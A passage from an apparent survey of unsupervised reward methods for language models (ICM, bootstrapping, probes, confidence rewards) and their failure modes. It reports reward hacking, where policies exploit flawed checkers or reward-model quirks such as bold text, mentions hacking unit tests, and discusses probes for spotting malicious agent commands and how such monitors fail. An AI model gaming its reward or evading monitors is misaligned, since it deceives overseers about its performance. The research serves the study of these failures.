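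They also trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using the same data and settings for both. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 preference pairs. That wasn't enough for reward models built on Qwen, which favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma ones. Two reward models from other developers still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write.

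Neither answer to the question about the greatest thing ever is wrong, and single words are a narrow test of values. But two base models with different leanings can't both neutrally summarize what people value. An endogenous reward would take these leanings directly from the probabilities, with no human preferences to weaken them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful text that fits the patterns it has learned. They suggest adding occasional feedback from people or fixed rules, which would bring back some of the human input the method was meant to replace.

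## Using labels the base model makes itself as a reward

A reward based on a base model's verdicts depends less on wording and style than one based on likelihood, but the model's verdicts on single examples are often little better than guesses. Wen and colleagues instead have the model judge many examples together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a coherent set of "True" and "False" labels. Engineers can then train a reward model on these labels as they would on human labels.

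### Labels that predict one another

In ICM, a person writes each example as a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", followed by "I think this Claim is". The label is the next word, "True" or "False". If the prompt also contains the other examples with their current labels, the model's next-token probabilities show how well those labels predict this one. Mutual predictability adds up the log-probabilities over all the examples:

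P = Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labeled examples),

where x_i is a claim and y_i is its label. P is never positive, and it is close to zero when each label is easy to guess from the rest. That should happen when all the labels follow one concept that the model already has.

It also happens for a trivial reason. After a long run of examples labeled "True", a base model expects another "True". ICM therefore counts contradictions as well. A person writes a rule c that equals 1 when two labels can't both be right and 0 otherwise, and I is the sum of c over all pairs of examples, with each pair counted in both orders. The rules are simple. If A is better than B, then B can't be better than A, and two solutions to a math problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ. The score to maximize is

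U = αP − I,

where α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues usually set it to 50.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means getting a program to pass its automatic checks without making it work. There are 16 ways to label the statements, but only four give opposite labels to the two statements in each pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4). The table uses invented probabilities to score three of those four and one labeling that breaks this pattern.

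| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first labeling favors honesty and correct code. The second reverses harmlessness but is just as systematic, and it is rejected only because the model encodes some of what "harmless" means. The third is consistent but follows no single concept. Contrast-consistent search cannot choose among the three because they all minimize its loss.

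With these numbers the last labeling scores highest, because a penalty of 4 is small when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs these directly.

### The search

Nobody can try every labeling of a few thousand examples. ICM starts with about eight examples that have random labels, then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an example, labeled or not, with a strong preference for unlabeled ones that the consistency rule links to examples already labeled.
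2. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable, given the others.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try the consistent combinations for that pair and switch to the best one if it raises U.
4. Keep the change if U has gone up overall. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly. At first, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 5, but after a thousand steps the chance is only about 2%. Keeping such changes early lets the search recover from bad starting labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

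### Why labels that fit together might be right

U doesn't refer to the right answers, so any accuracy has to come from what the model learned in pretraining. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain when this works. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of its joint probability: the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's probabilities, so the model can compress a more coherent set into fewer bits. ICM uses a similar quantity, but conditions each label on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

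In their example, a model estimates that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split evenly among four combinations, 17.5% each: mustard or some other sauce on the burger, with ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. For burgers alone, mustard (35%) is more likely than mayonnaise (30%), and for fries alone, ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise. But the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. Choosing answers for coherence can therefore change the ones a model would give one at a time, which helps if the model is better at judging which answers belong together than at judging each one.

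Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on worst-case accuracy for methods that combine coherence with some correct labels. The bound is highest when the model used to measure coherence is as close as possible to the source of the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. They note that the model with the highest bound may not perform best, and they only conjecture that coherence is enough without any explicit correct labels. The guarantee also depends on how close the model is to the source of the correct answers. If the text a model learned from is consistently wrong about a subject, the most coherent labels will presumably be wrong too.

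### Results against correct and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to grade-school math problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and in the last task it says which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy in percent after the model learned from each kind of label.

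| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels on three tasks and beat human labels on the fourth. GPT-4o's labels were worse than ICM's on all four, even though GPT-4o had been post-trained with a lot of human feedback. Contrast-consistent search reached only 67%, 63% and 53% on the first three tasks. Five people who attempted the gender task were right about 60% of the time, so the base model could supply labels for that task that people could not.

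In the Alpaca experiment, each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four. One person's opinion is a noisy guide to what four people will prefer, and a model trained on a lot of human text may predict the majority better. ICM's lead of 2.5 points could therefore mean that the base model predicts typical preferences well. This ability is useful in a reward, but it doesn't show that the model has better judgment than people.

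ICM's mistakes also differ from random ones. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Prompts that used these labels performed substantially worse than prompts that used ICM's on all the tasks they compared. Since both sets of labels had the same number of errors, the kind of error must matter. ICM's errors probably fit how the model already represents the task, so they don't make the concept less clear as random errors do.

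The consistency rule was essential on Alpaca. Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the rule made the results only moderately worse.

The test with poems about the sun showed that ICM fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the pairs of poems, and the 70-billion-parameter model was instructed only to judge which poem was better.

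### From labels to an assistant

The first version of the paper reported a training run with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the current version reports a different run with Anthropic's larger Claude 4 Sonnet. Conversations used to train a commercial assistant can run to thousands of tokens, so the labeled examples no longer fit in one prompt, and Wen and colleagues used fine-tuning instead. They split the examples into groups, trained the model on the current labels of all but one group, and had it relabel the group left out. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident in and changed the others to agree with it. They then repeated the process with the new labels.

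A reward model trained on the resulting labels scored one assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. A second reward model, trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, did the same for another assistant. Both assistants trained for 250,000 episodes and then answered prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. A production-grade reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored their answers.

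The two assistants did equally well on average. The unsupervised one scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were especially good. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. This is the most realistic demonstration so far that a base model's own labels can serve as a reward. But the judge was another of the company's reward models, so any bias it shares with the ICM labels would have favored the unsupervised assistant.

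Results are more mixed on RewardBench, which tests the reward models directly. The average accuracy of ICM reward models trained with 5,000 unlabeled pairs rose from 0.69 with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.79 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Reward models trained with 5,000 human labels did slightly worse than ICM for Haiku but better for Sonnet. The difference was clearest on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where most of the reward models scored close to chance and Sonnet with human labels reached 0.66. So the larger model produced better labels, as the elicitation view predicts, but it also gained more from human labels.

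Joint labeling can also be used to reward individual steps of a solution. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) placed a mark for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of several math solutions at once and scored the marks by a language model's probabilities for them. A reward model trained on this score was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error than the same language model judging each solution separately. The joint score tended to be highest when every solution got the same label, as happens with ICM without its consistency rule, and they had to correct for this. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the result doesn't show what a base model could do.

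### What random labels can do

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM were responsible for its performance. They used the same datasets and base models but replaced the search with much simpler methods. The simplest method prompts the model with a few randomly labeled examples, half "True" and half "False", followed by the claim to judge.

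They measured how much of the accuracy gap between a bare prompt and a prompt full of correct labels each method closes. On GSM8K, for instance, accuracy was about 51% with the bare prompt, 61% with four randomly labeled examples and 68% with sixteen correctly labeled ones, so random labels closed 10 of the 17 points, or 59%. Across the datasets in their main comparison, random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within a point of prompting with correct labels.

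Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so they can help only by showing the model the kind of question and the form of the answer. Part of the problem was that the original prompts ended with a stray space. When a Llama model processes ordinary text, a number usually follows such a space, so the bare prompt led it to predict numbers instead of "True" or "False".

This is mixed evidence for the elicitation view. A prompt with no information about the answers raised the models' accuracy, so they must already have been able to judge many of these claims. But much of ICM's improvement over guessing comes from learning the task format. Matching the accuracy reached with correct labels is also less impressive when random labels do almost as well.

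Format is only part of the explanation. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels stalled at 61%, and closing the rest of the gap took better labels, many of which the model could supply itself. Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions from one round into the prompt for the next, and enforced logical consistency between rounds. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap in fine-tuning. They conclude that bootstrapping and consistency are the most useful parts of ICM. Their results show that most of the benefit is available without explicitly searching for labels with high mutual predictability. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping may raise it indirectly by making each new label depend on the old ones.

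More training data helps fine-tuning on correct labels but not most of the simple unsupervised methods. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used up to about 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 more percentage points, while most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing and some fell to between 50% and 55%. This is probably because a large set of correct labels teaches the model things it didn't know, which labels it makes itself cannot do. Nobody has reported how ICM does with this much data, though the results with Claude 4 Sonnet suggest a similar pattern.

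### A leak and a failed rerun

Shrivastava and colleagues point out a more specific problem with TruthfulQA, which is that ICM's consistency rule for this dataset uses the correct labels. Two answers to the same question must receive the same label if the dataset marks both as true or both as false, and different labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A model that is unsure about Saint Petersburg can still easily label London false, and under the rule Saint Petersburg must then get the same label.

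This matters because TruthfulQA is built around popular errors, which most experiments on truth directions in base models have lacked. Without the leak, 90.9% would be strong evidence that a base model can distinguish what is true from what people commonly believe. The leak makes the exact figure unreliable, but it probably explains only part of the result, since results were only moderately worse without the rule, and bootstrapping without the rule also moved accuracy toward the level reached with correct labels.

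The search was hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM on 256 Alpaca examples, using the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the run finished. On the gender task, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Other researchers they spoke to had similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would have given good labels, but finding the peak requires correct labels to check against, which an unsupervised method is not supposed to have.

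Qiu and colleagues saw a milder form of this when a small post-trained Llama model repeatedly revised its own answers to GSM8K problems in light of one another. Accuracy averaged 24.9% at the start and 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but this slightly overstates the method's performance because choosing the best round partly selects for luck. In earlier trials, the answers had sometimes collapsed into a set that was coherent but mostly wrong. To fix this, they drew half of the new answers without reference to the current ones.

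ICM is also slow. At each step the model must re-evaluate every label so far, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that all these tests may make the methods look better than they are. They consider the tests unusually easy because the datasets have roughly equal numbers of true and false claims and no distracting feature more prominent than the right answer.

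### Moral labels

Moral judgment is a natural use for ICM, because people disagree about the labels and good ones are expensive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to four base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They used three datasets:

- Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, from which they drew 2,024 claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice"
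- ETHICS, with 1,024 examples for each of four kinds of moral reasoning
- 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 social groups, which test for bias

On Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. With a bare prompt, Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than guessing, and Llama-3.1-70B was correct about 75% of the time. On ETHICS, the gains varied with the kind of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent for the cases Alizadeh and colleagues highlight.

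| Kind of reasoning | Model | Bare prompt | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: was this clearly wrong? | Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 86 |
| | Mistral-7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice: is this excuse or claim reasonable? | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58 | 80 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | under 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarianism: which situation is more pleasant? | Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 60 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 82 |
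| | Mistral-7B | 49 | 60 |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak results on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the problem may lie partly in the task itself. One example compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one that made him giggle and one that tired him enough for a nap. The differences are slight, and it is less obvious what single concept would make the labels predict one another.

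These results suggest that base models can apply ordinary moral standards without human labels, but the bare prompt is a poor baseline. Random labels recovered much of the gap on other tasks, and Alizadeh and colleagues did not include them as a control. But ICM also outperformed the chat models they tested, which can already follow the format. On ETHICS, ICM's labels did somewhat worse than chat models fine-tuned on human labels, though fine-tuning the base models on the ICM labels made up most of the difference.

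The labels that ICM matched are consensus judgments, like those in the probing experiments on morality. Much of ETHICS contains only items on which English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain agreed, for example by four votes out of five.

In the test for bias, a model fails if it denies that some group has a right. Averaged over the four models, the failure rate was 11.97% for base models with a bare prompt, 9.85% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Some of the failures may not be bias, because some statements are about the rights people have and others are about the rights they should have. A model that denies that people in a dictatorship have a right could be describing the world accurately. Consistent with this, all the models failed less often on statements about the rights people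 should have.

The design of ICM may also account for some of the gain. The same right appears with 213 groups, and the expected label is the same for each. ICM prefers labels that predict one another, so it will tend to make exceptions match the rest, whether or not the model judges the groups equally. This could be useful in a reward, but it would do harm where groups should be treated differently, for instance where a disability calls for an accommodation.

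Alizadeh and colleagues then used the moral labels to train a reward model. ICM first labeled 4,000 Norm Bank examples. The researchers trained a reward model based on Mistral on those examples and used it to label the rest of the set of about 199,000. They then trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model agreed with human judgments on 71.3% to 75.4% of new examples, slightly less often than a reward model trained on human labels. This is below the 81% or more that ICM's own labels achieved, so some accuracy was probably lost in passing the labels from one model to the next.

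They used both reward models for 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the unsupervised reward model won 71.7% of direct comparisons with the other policy. The unsupervised reward model was slightly less accurate, so it is unclear why it would produce a much better policy, and the win rate depends heavily on who or what judges the comparisons.

### Whose judgment the labels express

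Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, show that the most coherent labels change with how the task is introduced, which would not happen if the base model had one coherent set of values. They ran ICM on Llama-3.1-70B separately for each of 13 countries and three American political affiliations, using questions from opinion surveys. They then gave each group's labels as examples to an instruction-tuned version of the model, which predicted the group's answers to new questions.

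Predictions based on ICM labels were right 71.7% of the time for countries, compared with 71.2% for labels taken from the surveys. For political affiliations, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When Mahbub and colleagues made the labels less coherent but kept them equally accurate, prediction accuracy fell by about eight points for both countries and political affiliations. Wen and colleagues had also found that coherence matters apart from the number of correct labels.

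The same base model can therefore produce one coherent set of labels for Democrats and another for Republicans, depending on the description in the prompt. The simulation view predicts this. Farquhar and colleagues' worry about finding the wrong consistent feature also applies, but it is less serious here because a few words in the prompt are often enough to select the right one. The question "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?" names no group, so a reward model trained on it presumably gets the values of whatever judge the base model associates with that question.

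ICM examples brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and results for Brazil got worse. For Nigeria, accuracy reached 70% when Mahbub and colleagues added four human labels on the questions where the model was least certain, but only 42% with four labels on randomly chosen questions. A few human labels can therefore help a lot if the questions are well chosen, although this comparison covers only three countries.

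### What people still supply

ICM doesn't use correct labels for individual examples, but people still make most of the other decisions, and the experiments show how much the results depend on them.

| Human input | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Description of the task | Naming a different country or party gives different labels. With no mention of the sun, the poem task is hopeless. |
| Choice of examples | Even with random labels, a few examples raise accuracy by showing the model what the task is. |
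| Consistency rule | Without one, Alpaca labels almost always become identical. On TruthfulQA, the rule contained part of the answer. |
| Settings and stopping point | The Alpaca rerun had good labels midway and useless ones soon after. |
| Checks on the result | Coherent labels can follow a concept other than the intended one. |

Someone has to collect the prompts and responses, and the responses in each comparison have to differ more in the quality being judged than in anything else. People who already knew the answers built most of the datasets here. An engineer gathering unlabeled examples for a new task would not know whether half of the claims were true, or whether two responses differed most obviously in length.

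Checking the labels is the hardest human task to eliminate. Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with a constitution, a set of principles for an assistant. People would write the principles, ICM would label which of two responses follows each one better, and those labels would be used to train a reward model. People would then have to confirm that the labels matched what they meant by each principle. On ordinary tasks, they could label a small sample themselves and compare. But ICM is meant for tasks that people can't judge reliably. For those, Wen and colleagues would rely on methods in which other AI systems help people evaluate the work.

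## Whether these rewards hold up on harder data and under training

A reward that needs no human labels would be most useful where people can't supply good ones, such as when spotting rare attacks or judging claims that experts disagree about. Most of the datasets so far are easier, with balanced labels, agreed answers and no distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these advantages, and used them to test base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

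The researchers tested prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and unsupervised probes, including contrast-consistent search (CCS). They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on labeled examples of an easy task, in this case saying which of two numbers is larger, and applies it to a hard one. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model. The unsupervised probes also relied on some labels, because the researchers picked the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary math problems and then treated whichever end of each probe's scale gave the better score as "true".

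### When another feature stands out

Each example in one dataset contains a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K math problem, along with the question of whether the first is more correct. The researchers made one randomly chosen solution in each pair stand out. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor gave the same answer as that solution. In the others, they gave the solution odd punctuation or put it in the past or future tense.

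The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most of them, and a changed tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion has the largest effect because agreement with a character is the most salient of the three features. But a professor's answer to a grade-school problem is usually right, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this professor is right only half the time, so a model judging correctness might reasonably give the opinion some weight.

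The next dataset, LIAR, consists of political statements rated by fact-checkers, and the statements' political leaning is unrelated to their accuracy. Every method correctly produced labels that matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. When the prompt instead asked whether it was factually correct, the labels still matched leaning better for every method except ensembles of probes built from the main directions of variation in the hidden states.

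A model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether many of these statements are accurate, but their wording often reveals their leaning. That can't explain a similar failure on comments from news sites, where the text itself shows whether a comment is sexually explicit. When the prompt asked about explicitness, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Most methods found a different concept here even though the prompt named the intended one, which it didn't do in the test with poems about the sun.

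### Rare attacks

Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, and without labels they won't know the exact proportion. This could be a problem for CCS, which subtracts the average hidden state separately for "True" and "False" answers. If every solution in the training set is correct, "True" is always the right answer, so this step should remove the difference between right and wrong along with the difference between the two words.

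CCS did significantly worse than on balanced data when all the training solutions were correct. But it did as well or better when all of them were incorrect, even though that should have been just as harmful. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising.

A more realistic dataset contains sequences of ten commands that an AI agent ran. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloads and runs dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, easy-to-hard generalization was the only method to achieve an AUROC above 0.75 at telling malicious sequences from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

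The probe that reached 0.87 was trained only on comparisons of numbers. It read the hidden state after "Yes" or "No" in answer to whether the commands were suspicious, so its success is further evidence that the larger base model has a fairly general representation of a correct answer. The unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data. A blog post on the same study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), attributes this partly to distracting features such as answer length. The prompts also used Llama's chat format, which is unfamiliar to a base model and may have lowered the scores.

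### As sure of politics as of arithmetic

The last stress test mixes GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no agreed answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. If G is the set of scores for math and P the set for politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P, the researchers measure relative confidence as

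½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²].

Suppose the math and political scores both average zero, and the math scores have a variance of 4. If the political scores stay closer to zero, with a variance of 0.25, relative confidence is 2 / 2.125, or 94%. If their variance is also 4, relative confidence is 50%. In the experiment, relative confidence was below 60% for every method that didn't use correct labels for the task, although some of these methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math problems.

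A low figure can have two causes. CCS mostly separated math from politics, which makes the last term in the formula large. Bootstrapping treated political claims like factual ones and marked all the liberal answers as correct. The bootstrapping failure would be worse in a reward for normative judgment, because training would push the policy toward one side of a dispute as strongly as toward correct arithmetic. The labels would also be consistent with each other, since "liberal" is a coherent concept.

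Some people would disagree that an intermediate score is right for these claims, because they think political questions have correct answers and might want a model to give those answers. They would still need a reason to trust this model's answers, and its confidence is not a reason if it is equally confident about everything.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried combining unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard generalization. The unsupervised methods were meant to find concepts that are salient in the hard data, and the labeled easy examples were meant to rule out the irrelevant concepts. One version trains a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and the usual loss on number comparisons.

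The other remedy is an ensemble, which adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some of them have found the right concept. One version adds each new probe's score if the probe agrees with the ensemble on more than half of the examples, and subtracts it otherwise. Another version uses both remedies and gives more weight to probes that do well on number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 on that task gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with 0.6.

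Neither remedy was reliable. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation avoided the political feature in LIAR but did not solve the problem with news comments. Taking the majority might fail if most of the probes detect toxicity, because their consensus will then reflect toxicity too.

The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct labels. Someone using the same methods to find lawbreaking by AI systems that people wouldn't notice would have no such labels. They could check that the methods' labels are confident and consistent, but they might still miss a failure until it did serious damage, because labels for political leaning would pass both checks. This is expected, given Farquhar and colleagues' proof that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy CCS.

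### From ranking responses to maximizing a score

A reward that did well on all of these datasets could still fail in training. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce the responses that score highest, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward overrates them.

Suppose the reward r is a response's true value v plus an error e. If both are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_e, the expected value of a response with reward r is

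E[v | r] = r · σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²).

If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, so on average half of its score is error. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the expected value is only 0.8. The reward with the smaller error would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, and the one with the larger error 65%. Many of the reward models in the earlier experiments had accuracies in or near this range.

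In this example, a higher reward still means a better response, but the improvement is smaller than it seems. The problem is worse when very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose both standard deviations are 1, and one response in 10,000 contains a trick that adds 20 to its reward and nothing to its value. A test on 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing the trick. But a response that scores 20 almost certainly contains it, and has an expected value of about zero. A policy that discovers the trick can use it in every response.

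The usual penalty for moving away from the original model may not prevent this. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) cites Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who argue that the penalty does not solve the problem when extreme errors are common enough.

Training a model on a flawed reward can quickly make its answers worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a fine-tuned model using an unreliable automatic checker as the reward. The checker initially accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of training, with 320 sampled responses in total, it accepted 99.4% and only 2.2% were correct. The same thing happened in all five runs. Anyone who looked only at the reward would have thought training was going very well. This checker was poor from the start, so accuracy might have fallen less with a better one.

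### The highest-scoring answers

One way to anticipate such failures is to look for the highest-scoring responses before training a policy. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten reward models trained on human preferences. They scored every possible one-token answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, as in the later study of inherited values. There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

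Many of the top answers were sensible, such as "love" and "freedom". But one Gemma model ranked "miraculous" above "miracle", although the question calls for a noun. It also gave a very high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own. "Sonder", "depends" and "impossible" were among the words that scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever. Some of the lowest scores went to neutral words for groups of people. The researchers suspect that these words had appeared too often in responses that raters rejected.

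For longer answers, they used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. In the Gemma model, "LOVE" scored about 4.6 alone and about 9.0 in bold, with a pair of asterisks on each side. One of the highest-scoring answers the algorithm found to a similar question ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A policy that starts out writing fluent English might never reach that answer, but it could easily learn to overuse bold type.

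More common words also tended to score higher, even when the question asked for the worst thing ever. This suggests that some of the base model's preference for likely text carries over into the reward, along with the value biases described earlier.

The reward models agreed least with people about the items that people ranked highest and lowest. Christian and colleagues had the models score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked by comparing two at a time. The rank correlation between models and people averaged 0.29 overall, 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Correlations are usually lower when the items span a narrow range, and the visitors were not a representative sample. Still, a policy trained to maximize a reward will end up near the top of the scale, where these reward models are worse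 at telling good from better than the overall correlation suggests.

### Rewards based on the model's own confidence

Human preferences could at least correct these reward models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards without that correction, which a model derives from its own confidence or from agreement among its answers. One of these, the average log-probability of a response, is closely related to the endogenous reward. Performance rose and then fell with every such method the paper tested. The timing of the fall depended mainly on what the model was like before this training, and less on engineering choices.

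He and colleagues explain this by showing that these rewards all strengthen preferences the model already has. Under majority voting, for example, the model answers a problem several times and earns a reward for giving its most common answer. If 60% of its answers are the same, training moves that share toward 100%, and the reward rises equally whether the shared answer is right or wrong. When it is wrong, training gradually eliminates the right answers.

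Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, and so did a different kind of reward, in which the model verifies answers to problems that are easier to check than to solve. That evidence is preliminary, but it fits the earlier finding that a model's judgment of a finished answer can be more informative than the answer's probability.

Stopping at the peak would again require correct answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people supply correct labels for a few carefully chosen examples and the model labels the rest.

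### Probe readings as rewards

A probe can also supply a reward. Three studies from 2026 trained policies with rewards computed from hidden states: Wolf and colleagues; Prasad, Watts and colleagues, in *Features as Rewards*; and Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *Silence the Judge*. All three took the hidden states from post-trained models.

| Study | What the reward is meant to measure | Labels behind it | Is the model being read frozen? |
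|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Whether a false claim has been corrected or retracted | Judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes |
| Wolf and colleagues | Whether a practice problem has the right difficulty | Another model's success on each problem | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether reasoning is correct | None | No, it is the policy itself |

If the reward is computed from the policy's own hidden states, training might raise it by changing how the policy represents a response, without improving the response. Computing the hidden states with a frozen copy of the original model prevents this, because the reward then depends only on the text the policy writes. The policy can still learn to write text that the probe overrates.

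Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. Gemini, with access to web search, judged the claims in Gemma's answers and Gemma's attempts to fix them. The researchers then trained probes to predict those judgments. When a probe flags a claim, the policy can keep, retract or correct it. The reward for a retraction or correction is the probe's score multiplied by the frozen model's ratings of how readable and relevant the text is.

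False claims fell by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the policy making fewer of them initially. Another 13 came from fixing the flagged claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting the fixes while the policy was still writing the answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model also improved substantially when the same probes flagged its claims, so the 58% does not measure what the policy learned from the reward.

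The controls rule out some simple explanations. The policy still made about 63 claims per answer and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Gemini preferred the policy's answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time, so general quality had not dropped. However, Gemini provided both the training labels and the final evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a policy that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would still score too well.

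In the same study, choosing the best of 256 attempted fixes by probe worked almost 15 percentage points better than choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. This bears on the disagreement test because it shows that Gemma's hidden states contained information about quality that its ratings did not convey, though some of the probes' advantage probably came from Gemini's labels.

Wolf and colleagues trained a model to write practice problems that another model, the solver, would get right one to three times in eight attempts. Measuring this during training is slow, so they labeled a few thousand problems in advance and trained a probe to predict the labels. For code puzzles written for a 3-billion-parameter solver, training on the probe's predictions raised the share with the right difficulty from 10.1% to 20.0%, as measured by the solver itself. Training directly on the solver's results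 raised it only to 14.0% and used more than twice as many attempts.

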